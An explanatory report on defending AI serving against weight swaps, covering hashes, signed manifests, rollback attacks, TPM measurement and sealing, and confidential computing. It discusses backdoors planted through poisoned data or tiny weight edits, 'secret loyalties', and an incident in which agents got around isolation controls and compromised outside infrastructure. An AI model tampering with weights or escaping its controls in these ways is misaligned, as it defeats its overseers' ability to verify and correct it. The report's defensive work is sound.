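# Hardware-enforced integrity checks for AI serving: trusted platform modules and confidential computing

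## The proposal to check a model's hash before it answers

Hardware-enforced integrity checking is a proposed safeguard for companies that run AI models as a service. Such a company trains a model, tests it, approves it and copies it to many servers. An intruder or a dishonest employee could substitute another model, so the servers might not run the one that passed the tests. Under the proposal, each server computes a short fingerprint of the model it is about to run, and hardware compares that fingerprint with an approved value before the model answers any requests.

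### Weights and the path they travel

A language model is a very long calculation, and its *weights* are the numbers it uses to transform input data into predicted outputs (The Hacker News, 2026). Training sets the weights through small adjustments repeated over a huge body of text. The weights and the code that runs the calculation together determine what the model outputs. An engineer can read a change to the code, but a change to the weights is harder to interpret because it alters some of several billion numbers, none of which means much on its own.

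The weight files are large. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion weights, takes up 16.38 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. At the same precision, Llama-3.1-405B takes up roughly 810 gigabytes.

During training and at its end, the developer saves the weights to files, together called a checkpoint. The checkpoint goes into storage, typically a cloud object store or a network file system that many machines share. When a server starts, a program reads the files into host memory (the ordinary memory beside the main processor) and then copies them into the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. A big model does not fit on one GPU, so the program splits its blocks of weights across several. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the whole start-up at around 50 seconds for models under ten billion weights, 160 seconds at about 70 billion, and 300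 seconds above 400 billion.

Servers go through this start repeatedly, and each time they could load something other than the intended model. Yuan and colleagues list the occasions: a provider with many models loads some of them only on demand, a burst of requests requires extra servers, an update to the weights or configuration forces a full reload, and crashed servers have to restart.

Copies of the weights can also remain in host memory. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a server started about as fast from a shared network file system as from local storage (11.07 against 10.90 seconds), because the operating system had kept the weights in host memory after the first read. A restarted server may therefore load its weights without reading the disk. Some systems make such copies deliberately. FlashServe, described in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), stages snapshots of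 the weights in host memory, which cuts the start-up delay by a factor of up to 49 compared with loading from cloud object storage.

An attacker could replace the weights in several places. One is the store, where a single overwritten file reaches every server that loads it later. Another is the setting that specifies which file a server loads. An attacker could also target the copies in host memory and GPU memory, which are harder to reach but closer to the answer the user gets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, mentions a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to gain access. A *weight swap* is any unauthorised replacement of approved weights with others. The *serving stack* is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer.

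### Integrity, and who would attack it

Security engineers usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies this division to AI. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, but the model still answers as before. Flooding the data centre with traffic until the service fails attacks availability. Integrity means that the weights, the training data and the infrastructure stay free of secret or unauthorised modification. A company could keep its weights secret and still serve the wrong ones, so protecting confidentiality does not guarantee integrity.

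Banerjee and Aarne think that market pressure protects availability, since outages cost money, and that *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, has begun to address confidentiality. They know of no equivalent framework for integrity.

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on integrity by purpose. *Sabotage* makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or wasteful of computing power. Benchmarks and performance monitoring should catch much of this, although Banerjee notes in an earlier blog post that some attacks might hurt real work without changing benchmark scores. *Subversion* makes the model serve the attacker. In its mildest form, the model has a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears in its input. For example, it might write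 insecure code only when the surrounding files look like those of a US government agency. In the long run, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker in all sorts of situations without a trigger. They did not think models at the time were capable of this.

A weight swap could deliver any of these, and the attacker can train the replacement elsewhere, at leisure. As for who might try, Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker:

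| Attacker | Abilities | Way in | Likelihood, according to Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Very high: large budgets, software flaws unknown to the defender | Network intrusion, recruited employees, suppliers, social engineering | Most likely of the four |
| Insiders | High: legitimate access, knowledge of the systems and of gaps in monitoring | Direct internal access | Moderate |
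| Misaligned AI agents (systems with goals their developers did not intend) | Depend on the model | Direct internal access | No estimate; a near-future concern |
| Terrorist organisations | Limited | Poisoned public datasets | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

They leave out ordinary criminals, for whom theft or ransomware pays better.

Fewer of the attackers on Banerjee and Aarne's list are relevant to a weight swap. Terrorist organisations drop out because, in their account, these groups plant text in public datasets and never come near the serving stack. Insiders matter a great deal, and executives are a difficult case because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The entry on AI agents is the most out of date. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models probably lacked the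 ability to carry out such an attack. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lazare, veni foras* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around their isolation controls during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with some safeguards off, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights for the public. The incident makes the ability look much less remote, though it is not evidence of an agent trying to tamper with a model.

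### Swapped weights and poisoned training data

Banerjee and Aarne regard data poisoning as the main danger, ahead of the weight swap. In data poisoning, the attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. Poisoning the data for pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, requires no access to the company, because much of that text comes from the public internet. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used later in training usually takes an insider, who can also study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoors are hard to detect afterwards because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

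Comparing hashes does not protect against poisoned training data, because the poisoning happens before the hash is recorded. Training builds the backdoor into the weights. The company tests the weights, finds nothing wrong, approves them and records their hash. Every server then loads the approved weights and passes the check, with the backdoor still in place. A matching hash shows only that the weights are the ones the company approved. Data audits and model testing are needed to judge whether it should have approved them.

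Conversely, even if a company guards its training data perfectly, an attacker who can reach its deployment systems could load their own model. Banerjee writes that this "sidesteps every data-level defense entirely".

Direct editing of the approved weights falls between poisoning and wholesale replacement. Banerjee and Aarne gave it low priority because crude edits leave traces: weights set to zero are easy to see, and random noise raises the model's error above the values logged during training. That assessment now looks too optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues have shown that a very small edit to stored weights can plant a backdoor that standard benchmarks miss. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, and quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as explaining that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Without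 the original, the detector that Zeng and colleagues describe flagged 91.4% of the altered models and raised a false alarm on 9.7% of the clean ones. Comparison with the original reveals any edit, however small. An unauthorised edit therefore counts as a weight swap here, and a hash allows the comparison to be made with little computation.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic *hash* function takes a file of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, but a slightly different file gives one that looks unrelated. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) includes a small demonstration with ten successive versions of a classifier, in which each version's hash also covers the previous hash. Adding 0.01 to the weights of the third version changed about half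 the bits of the final hash, as expected if each bit were random. The same applies to models of any size, because the function works on bytes, whatever they represent.

Different files with the same hash must exist, because a 16.38-gigabyte file has about 131 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 131 billion possible files of that size but only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. The hash protects against substitution because a matching file is so hard to find. There is no known practical shortcut for SHA-256, so an attacker who wants a second file to match a given hash has to keep trying files, each with a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success. That takes about 10⁷⁷ attempts on average. At a billion billion attempts per second, the search would last around 10⁵⁹ seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

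An insider who prepares both files, a harmless one for approval and a malicious one to serve, has an easier task, because any pair with the same hash will do. Finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at the same speed. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Researchers have found ways to produce such pairs for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so careful engineers no longer rely on them for this purpose.

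The approved value, called the *reference hash*, also needs protection. If it is stored in a file next to the weights, an attacker who can overwrite one can probably overwrite both. To make such a change detectable, the person who approves the model uses a private key to compute a *digital signature* over the reference hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but producing a valid one for a different hash without the private key is infeasible. *BadEngram* (2026) reports testing this method on a full production model, using a signed list of the hashes of all its files. The check accepted the original and rejected a tampered version. The method does not help if the files were already malicious when someone signed them, if the attacker controls the signing system, or if the weights change after the check.

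A program also has to compare the hashes. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small working example in which the onboard computer of an experimental vehicle periodically hashes the weights and settings of its object-recognition model and compares the result with a value in protected storage. If the two don't match, the computer logs the event, switches to a previously verified backup, and restores the trusted files. This all relies on the comparison program, and an attacker who could replace it could substitute one that always reports a match. A second program could check the first, but the second would need checking too.

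The regress has to stop at a component that people assume works correctly, called the *root of trust*. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian information-security glossary, gives the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, that the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". It must therefore be secure by design, according to NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Designers often put it in hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into a device), which should be harder to alter for an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

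### Banerjee's four claims

*AI Integrity* already outlines the idea. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers periodically verify that the models they serve match reference hashes, ideally through "a hardware-enforced channel". They limit this recommendation to serving. Weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable reference hash to compare them with, and they leave that problem to further research.

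Dave Banerjee, a researcher at IAPS, extends the idea in *Securing AI infrastructure to prevent backdoors and sabotage* (2026), a post on The Substrate, the newsletter of the institute's compute policy team. He makes four claims.

1. Companies should compare the weights they serve with a stored reference hash.
2. A trusted platform module (TPM) could force that comparison before the server handles any request. A TPM is a chip, or a virtual equivalent, that stores records of what a machine has loaded, signs them and guards keys.
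3. Confidential computing could do so too. This is a family of processor features that shield a running program's memory from the machine's operator and from the other software on it.
4. Most of this is already solved, though a hardware-enforced mechanism may need new research.

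## Which files are hashed and who approves the reference hash

Banerjee's first claim is that companies should compare the weights they serve with a reference hash. The weights in a GPU's memory are usually different bytes from the checkpoint that training produced, even when nobody has tampered with them. If a company recorded only the checkpoint's hash and compared it with what its GPUs held, servers that nobody had tampered with would fail the check.

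### From the checkpoint to the GPU

Companies often *quantise* weights, which means storing them at lower precision to save memory. A simple method divides each weight by a fixed step and keeps the nearest whole number. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.1237 becomes 12, and the GPU later treats it as 0.12. Using one byte per weight instead of two cuts the model's size by about half. Nobody can recover the original checkpoint from the quantised weights and hash that instead, because 0.1201 also becomes 12. Rounding also changes the model's behaviour slightly, so the company should test the quantised version as well as the original.

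According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company splits its Claude models across tens of chips or more. Splitting doesn't change the model's weights, but each chip holds a different slice with a different hash, and the slices change if the company uses more chips. Anthropic can either record a hash for every slice or hash the files beforehand and trust the loading program to split them correctly.

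*Compilation* turns a model into a program for a particular kind of chip. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a compiler in which a builder picks the fastest available routine for each layer of the model on the target GPU, then writes out a binary file called an engine. By default, an engine works only on the type of device where it was built, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*.

*Adapters* are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a common kind of adapter adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. These hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million. If the company merges the adapter into the base weights, their hash changes. If the server loads the adapter as a separate file, the base weights still match their reference hash even though the model behaves differently,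 so a check that covers only the base weights would miss a malicious adapter.

One model name can stand for many approved hashes. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each platform needs its own optimisations. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that producers sign every version separately, including those derived from an earlier model by fine-tuning or quantisation.

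A signature on the converted file doesn't show that it came from the tested checkpoint. An attacker who controls the conversion machine could convert a different model instead. The best protection is to make the conversion repeatable. The company records the tool, its version and all its settings, and a second machine under different control converts the same checkpoint. If the two outputs have the same hash, an attacker could have substituted a different model only by compromising both machines or the tool itself.

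Plain rounding is easy to repeat, but compilation is harder. According to a reply in *TensorRT Plan Building Deterministic*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, two engine files built at different times may differ. In another thread, *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, a user describes working around this by saving the routines that the builder chose and having it read them back in the next build. If a company can't make a conversion repeatable, it has to trust the machine that performed it.

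### Files other than the weights

Weights do nothing until other software feeds them text and turns their output back into words. Several other components can change the answers without touching a single weight:

| Component | Purpose | Possible effect of an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads, and back | The model receives different input from what the user typed |
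| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions, its defaults and often which files to load | The server loads a malicious adapter, or answers become more random |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | The model takes a political line or drops a safety rule |
| Serving code | Runs the calculation and selects each word | Chosen users get answers from another model |

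A few words in a system prompt can change how well a model performs. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When the company later ran a broader set of tests, two models' scores fell by 3% on one of them, and it removed the instruction. The change did not affect the underlying service that runs the models, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

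A company can hash the tokenizer, configuration and serving code like any other files. System prompts are harder to hash because servers often insert the date, the user's settings or a list of tools. The company can approve the fixed template and the code that fills it in, but it can't approve every resulting prompt in advance.

### Signing a list of files

With so many files, somebody has to approve the set as a whole. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the weakness of signing each one separately: people can mix signed files that were never meant to work together. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, avoids this with one signature over a complete list. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, and the documentation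 for its software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), fills in the details. The process runs as follows:

1. A signing program hashes each file and writes a *manifest*, a list that pairs every file's path with its hash. For very large files it can hash separate portions, an idea that Merkle trees take further.
2. The program puts the manifest into a standard layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It can also compute a single root hash to stand for the whole model.
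3. The signer signs the manifest. This can be done with an ordinary private key, a company certificate, or a short-lived certificate that the Sigstore service ties to the signer's login.
4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
5. Before using the model, the recipient checks that the signature is valid and that it comes from someone they have decided to trust.
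6. The recipient's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. One mismatch makes the whole verification fail.

In a demonstration, Red Hat engineers signed a two-billion-weight model, then deleted its configuration file without changing the weights, and verification failed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running this check as late as possible, ideally just before the server loads the model from disk into memory.

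Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then uses a free tool to check the model against the signature.

NVIDIA's signature protects the model on its way to the customer, and it shows that the basic method works for a whole catalogue of models. It doesn't protect every step between training and a served answer. A customer who compiles the downloaded model with TensorRT creates a new file that the signature doesn't cover. The customer also chooses whether to run the verification tool, and could load the model after a failed check. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and the Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider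 could alter the model between the end of training and publication. It therefore recommends signing both when training ends and just before publication.

### Approval by several people, and public logs

A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, so if one employee can use that key alone, a dishonest employee or a thief with the key can approve a malicious model. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, addresses this by requiring signatures from a minimum number of keys. If a company has five approvers and requires three signatures, a thief with two keys can't approve a model. The specification also forbids keeping a key on an automated, connected system if clients ultimately rely on that key to trust the files they install. It works with any kind of file, so a company could use it to distribute model manifests.

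The extra signatures only help if the approvers know what they are signing. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, and nobody can tell from them whether they belong to the model that passed the safety tests. The approval software needs to show each person which tests the company ran on the model with that exact hash and how the conversion from the checkpoint went. Otherwise three people may approve whatever the first one sends them.

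Sigstore makes misuse of the keys easier to notice by recording signings in a log that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to delete from. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Google, which helped build the signing software, says a public log also stops an attacker from quietly giving different users different versions. But the log alone only helps people discover a bad approval afterwards. Sigstore also supports private logs, which would keep release plans confidential but prevent outsiders from checking.

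Apple runs AI requests on servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. In *11th June 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the company's promise that users' devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly logged software. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA GPUs, and kept the rule that devices trust only software Apple has approved (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Apple publishes the software for inspection, but an AI company that wants to keep its weights secret could publish their hashes instead, since outsiders have no practical way to reconstruct the weights from a hash.

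### Old versions with valid signatures

When a company withdraws a model because users have found a way around its safeguards, the old files still match the old manifest, and the signature on that manifest is still mathematically valid. An attacker can therefore perform a weight swap by putting the old files back, without forging anything. The Update Framework calls this a rollback attack. In a related attack, called a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending a server the same outdated approval so that it never receives a newer one.

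The framework protects against both with version numbers and expiry dates. A server records the highest version it has seen and rejects anything lower. An automated process regularly signs a dated statement that identifies the current list of approved files, and the server rejects statements that have expired. The dated statement matters most for a newly started server, which may have no record of earlier versions. The list also specifies which versions belong together, so an attacker can't combine the current weights with an old system prompt.

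A company sometimes has good reason to return to an earlier version. Anthropic, for example, reversed several changes while fixing the serving bugs described below. Under a scheme like this, its engineers would have had to approve the old files again under a new, higher version number. Reapproval takes time during an emergency, so a company would be tempted to keep a way to skip it, which an attacker could then use.

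### The change to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. It began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, Grok's maker, called the change unauthorised and admitted that its code review process "was circumvented". Its full statement appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

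In 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt for the chatbot's racist responses. A check on the weights would not have detected this change. A check on the prompt template could have stopped it, provided that the person responsible was unable to approve a new reference hash. xAI has not explained how that person got round the review. If its systems had automatically signed whatever reached the final stage of deployment, the altered prompt might have received a valid signature too. Requiring a second person's approval would have made that harder. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

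xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Two months later Grok produced antisemitic posts, and the company blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out, that text was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so the servers could run a prompt that the public had never seen. Under Apple's arrangement, an unlisted prompt would have cut the server off from its users.

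### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up to handle much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- On 25 August, the company installed a faulty setting on its TPU servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
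- On the same day, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in the TPU compiler, which could make the system overlook the most probable word.

Anthropic attributes the complaints to infrastructure bugs alone and reports no change to the weights, so a hash check on the weights would have passed in all three cases.

Hashing the settings and code as well would probably not have helped, because Anthropic's own engineers had installed them on purpose and would have approved their hashes. In the first case, the servers may all have been running what they were supposed to run, and the mistake was in which server received the request. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, with no change to any file.

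A hash check would have helped rule out a weight swap early in the investigation. Anthropic also admits it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. A dated log of approved versions would have narrowed the search, though ordinary deployment records can do that too.

### A model poisoned before approval

Like a bare hash, a signature can't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights before approval. In the SolarWinds attack on conventional software, a hidden backdoor went unnoticed for months, partly because the software carried a valid signature (Pearcy, 2025, *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*). In 2023, Google proposed that model developers keep a signed record of the data and code used in training. Such a record would help investigators trace a poisoned dataset, but someone would still have to recognise that the data was poisoned.

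A signature made at the end of training exposes any change to the weights between then and the final approval. If someone tampers with the quantised or compiled version, repeating the conversion exposes it. Neither check detects tampering with the training data or training code.

Once someone finds the backdoor, the company can use the hash to look up every server that loaded the poisoned version and every later model it built from those weights. It can then withdraw the approval, and the protection against old versions stops an attacker from loading the poisoned model again.

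## What a trusted platform module can measure, report and withhold

An intruder who controls a server can skip the check against the signed manifest or replace the program that performs it. Banerjee's second claim is that a trusted platform module (TPM) could force the comparison before the server handles any request. Nearly every business laptop and server already contains a TPM, according to *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a post on the security engineer's blog Unmitigated Risk, which could keep hardware costs down. But a TPM can do only a few things, and it cannot block a server's answers.

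### How a TPM records measurements

The standard reference is the *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. The latest version on the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates from March 2026, but the operations described here have been in the standard for years.

A TPM has its own memory, which the rest of the computer can reach only through a fixed set of commands. In many machines it is a separate chip with a slow connection to the main processor. Its *platform configuration registers* (PCRs) each hold one hash. Software can't write a value of its choosing into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register with a new *measurement*, usually the hash of a file or program. The TPM joins the measurement to the old value, hashes the pair and stores the result:

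new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means writing one value directly after the other.

A toy hash function makes the effect easy to follow. Suppose H joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00, and the server measures its firmware (12), its operating system (45) and its model (78):

1. For the firmware, 0012 leaves a remainder of 12.
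2. For the operating system, 1245 leaves 81.
3. For the model, 8178 leaves 30.

If the server measured the model before the operating system, the second step would turn 1278 into 17 and the third would turn 1745 into 96. The final value therefore depends on both the measurements and their order.

Suppose that 78 was the hash of an unapproved model, and an intruder wants the register back at 81. With the toy function this is easy, because extending the register with 88 gives 3088, which leaves 81. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that restores the old value would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so the record of the unapproved model stays until the register resets. That normally happens when the machine restarts and measures everything again. A few registers can be reset without a restart. On PCs and servers, ordinary software can reset registers 16 and 23, so a company shouldn't record the hash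 of its weights there.

Nobody can work backwards from the final value to the measurements, so the software that takes them keeps an *event log*, which lists them in order. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the register. If the two match, the hashes in the log are the ones the TPM received.

### Measured boot and secure boot

The record is useful only if each program is measured before it runs. When a server powers on, the processor starts with a small piece of firmware, which serves as the root of trust for measurement. This firmware measures the next piece of firmware, extends a register with the hash, and only then runs that piece. The firmware then measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), and the bootloader measures the kernel (the operating system's core). Engineers call this process *measured boot*. If an intruder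 has replaced the kernel, the TPM records the replacement's hash before the replacement runs.

Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running. Under the Trusted Computing Group's stated philosophy, a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately, and someone else then decides how to respond.

*Secure boot* is a separate feature that blocks any program in the boot sequence without a valid signature. The firmware checks each signature against a list of trusted public keys. It will still run an old kernel with a known security hole if the signature is valid and the kernel isn't on the list of revoked software. Measured boot would record which kernel ran, so the two features work well together. Neither normally covers the weights, which a server loads after it has booted.

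### Quotes: reporting the registers to another machine

To find out what a server has measured, another machine, the *verifier*, asks for a signed report called a *quote*. GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation*, part of the documentation for an operating system, sets out a typical exchange:

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a *nonce*, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's software passes the nonce to the TPM and specifies which registers to report.
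3. The TPM hashes those registers together and signs the result along with the nonce.
4. The server sends back the quote, the register values, the event log and a certificate for the signing key.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and then examines the measurements.

The nonce prevents an intruder from replaying a quote that the server produced before the attack. The signing key stays inside the TPM, and software cannot write a fake quote and have the TPM sign it, because every genuine quote begins with a special marker and the TPM will not use this key on outside data that begins the same way. The certificate links the key to a real TPM. Without that link, an attacker could generate a key in software and sign anything with it.

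The verifier has to be a separate machine because an untrustworthy operating system can't reliably judge its own measurements, as the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *What does Remote Attestation buy you* point out. A failed verification has no effect until someone sets up a response to it. *Attestation Security*, the documentation for the open-source verifier Keylime, suggests using the result to raise an alert, authenticate a program or release a decryption key.

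### Sealing: making a secret depend on the registers

A TPM can also withhold a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, through *sealing*. A program gives the TPM the secret and a policy that specifies the values certain registers must hold. When software later requests the secret, the TPM compares the current registers with the policy and returns an error if they differ. The same kind of policy can control the use of a signing key that never leaves the TPM. If a register changes after the comparison but before the key is used, the authorisation fails.

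The simplest policy, which seals a secret to fixed register values, has a problem the Trusted Computing Group calls brittleness. A firmware update changes the values, and the server can no longer open its own secrets. *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)*, a manual page from the TPM command set tpm2-tools, describes the solution, which is to seal the secret to a public key instead. The policy then accepts any register values signed with the matching private key. An administrator signs the current values when sealing the secret, and after an update signs the new ones without having to reseal it.

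Whoever holds that private key can approve a malicious kernel, so a company should guard it as carefully as the key that approves models. A signature on last year's values also remains valid, so an intruder could reinstall last year's vulnerable kernel, present the old signature and obtain the secret. This is the same rollback attack, on boot software instead of models. To prevent it, the TPM standard lets a company instead store the current policy in the TPM's permanent memory, and the TPM accepts only that policy. The company then has to update the stored policy on every server and control who can change it.

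### BlindLlama and AICert

Mithril Security, a company that works on private AI services, combined these pieces in BlindLlama, an early system for serving language models. BlindLlama was mainly meant to convince users that nobody could read their prompts, but it also measured the weights. Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* explains the design. The server takes the usual measurements as it boots. BlindLlama's software then hashes the serving code, the model weights and the server's TLS certificate (the file that identifies it when a user opens an encrypted connection), and extends registers with the results. The software then obtains a quote and puts it in a proof file. The user's software checks the proof before it connects, and raises an error if any hash is wrong.

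If an intruder overwrites only the weights, the serving code hashes the new file, the register ends up with a different value, and the user's software rejects the server. The intruder could also replace the serving code with a version that loads the malicious weights but extends the register with the approved hash. That changes the measurement of the serving code, so the check still fails. The weights' measurement can be trusted only if every measurement before it is correct.

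Including the server's certificate in the proof also guards against an intruder who presents a valid proof from an untouched server on behalf of a tampered one. The user's software would detect that the certificate in the proof differs from the one used for its connection.

BlindLlama had two weaknesses. When Mithril Security wrote the documentation, Microsoft's Azure cloud provided no signed endorsement for the TPM's key, so users couldn't confirm that the key belonged to a genuine Azure TPM. The design also relied on the user's software to refuse a tampered server. Such a server would still answer anyone who didn't check it, which includes the users of an ordinary chatbot.

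The company's other system, AICert, applies the same method to training. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert records the base model and other inputs in register 14 before training, and the finished weights in register 8 afterwards. The quote then links the weights to the code and data that went into them. An AI company could use a similar record when it quantises or compiles a model, to show that the converted file came from the tested checkpoint. AICert can check the software against known values, but it has none for the inputs and outputs, so users must compare those hashes by hand. The documentation mentions SHA-1 hashes for some inputs. Because SHA-1 is broken, a dishonest supplier could prepare two files with the same hash, get one approved and train on the other.

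### Virtual TPMs in the cloud

Cloud customers rent virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor runs many of them on one physical computer. Giving each virtual machine its own chip would be impractical, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide virtual TPMs, which are software that accepts the same commands as the chip. Unlike a physical TPM, which keeps its registers in its own silicon, a virtual TPM depends on the software that runs it. Unmitigated Risk warns that anyone who compromises the hypervisor also compromises the virtual TPM.

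The risk of forged measurements depends on who runs the hypervisor. If an AI company rents its servers, its employees have no access to the cloud provider's hypervisor, so a dishonest engineer at the company would find it hard to forge measurements, but the company has to trust the provider. If the company runs its own hypervisors, the administrators who manage them could be the insiders it is worried about.

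Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone furthest towards making this convenient. It launched its virtual TPM in 2022 and added EC2 instance attestation in September 2025, which AWS (2025) presents as a way for customers to verify that a virtual machine runs trusted software. The customer builds a machine image, which is the complete contents of the disk the machine will start from. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the build process computes a hash of the whole image, including the applications. Once the machine is running, the customer compares its measurements with this reference hash. AWS's key service can also make the comparison and reject requests from a machine whose measurements don't match.

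Weights stored inside the image would be measured with it. That is workable for a small model, but Llama-3.1-405B would add about 810 gigabytes to the image, and every new version would need a new image. A company is more likely to have the machine download the weights after it starts. The image's measurement then covers the download program but not the weights, so the program has to check them itself. AWS also says that the measurements reflect the state at first boot. If an intruder changes a running machine, the measurements show the change only after a restart, and only if the change survives it.

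The attestation format requires some trust in AWS. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that the hypervisor signs the report, and that registers 0 and 1 always hold the same values so that AWS can update its early boot code without breaking customers' checks. Customers therefore can't use those registers to detect a change in that code. AWS's conference slides (2026) list a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. This should make it harder to attack a virtual TPM from a neighbouring virtual machine, although customers still depend on AWS to run the software that it proved correct.

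### Whether a TPM can force the comparison

Banerjee's claim would be literally true only if the TPM examined the weights, compared their hash with the approved one, and controlled whether the user's request reached the GPU.

A TPM normally receives hashes that other software has computed, so it doesn't examine the weights. The standard includes commands for sending it raw data to hash, but a common type of connection for TPM chips carries at most about 16.7 megabytes per second. At that speed, sending the weights of Llama-3.1-405B would take more than 13 hours, and a real chip would be slower. Software would also still decide what to send, so an intruder's loading program could send the approved file to the TPM and a malicious one to the GPU.

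A TPM can compare its registers against the values required by a sealing policy. It does so only when software requests a sealed secret or a protected key, so a server that requests neither runs without this comparison.

Requests go from the network to the main processor and on to the GPU without passing through the TPM, so a server with the wrong measurements answers them as quickly as any other. By default, the TPM will also sign a quote that contains those wrong measurements, because it is designed to report measurements accurately. It can withhold only a secret, or the use of a key, that somebody has tied to a policy.

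The TPM therefore has to withhold something the server needs. A key that the server must have to receive users' requests, such as the one it uses to identify itself to the rest of the company's network, is a better choice than the key that decrypts the weights. Without the network key, a tampered server could still run any model, but it would receive no requests from users. Withholding the decryption key helps keep the weights confidential, but it does little against a weight swap, because the attacker can bring other weights that need no decryption.

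Once the TPM has released a sealed secret into the server's memory, it can't take it back. A signing key that stays inside the TPM is safer, because the TPM enforces the policy every time the server uses the key. If the loading program extends a register with the hash of an unapproved model, the next attempt to sign fails. This works only if the loading program records the hash, so the server must also protect that program or have another component that can block the file.

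### Kernel rules that refuse unapproved files

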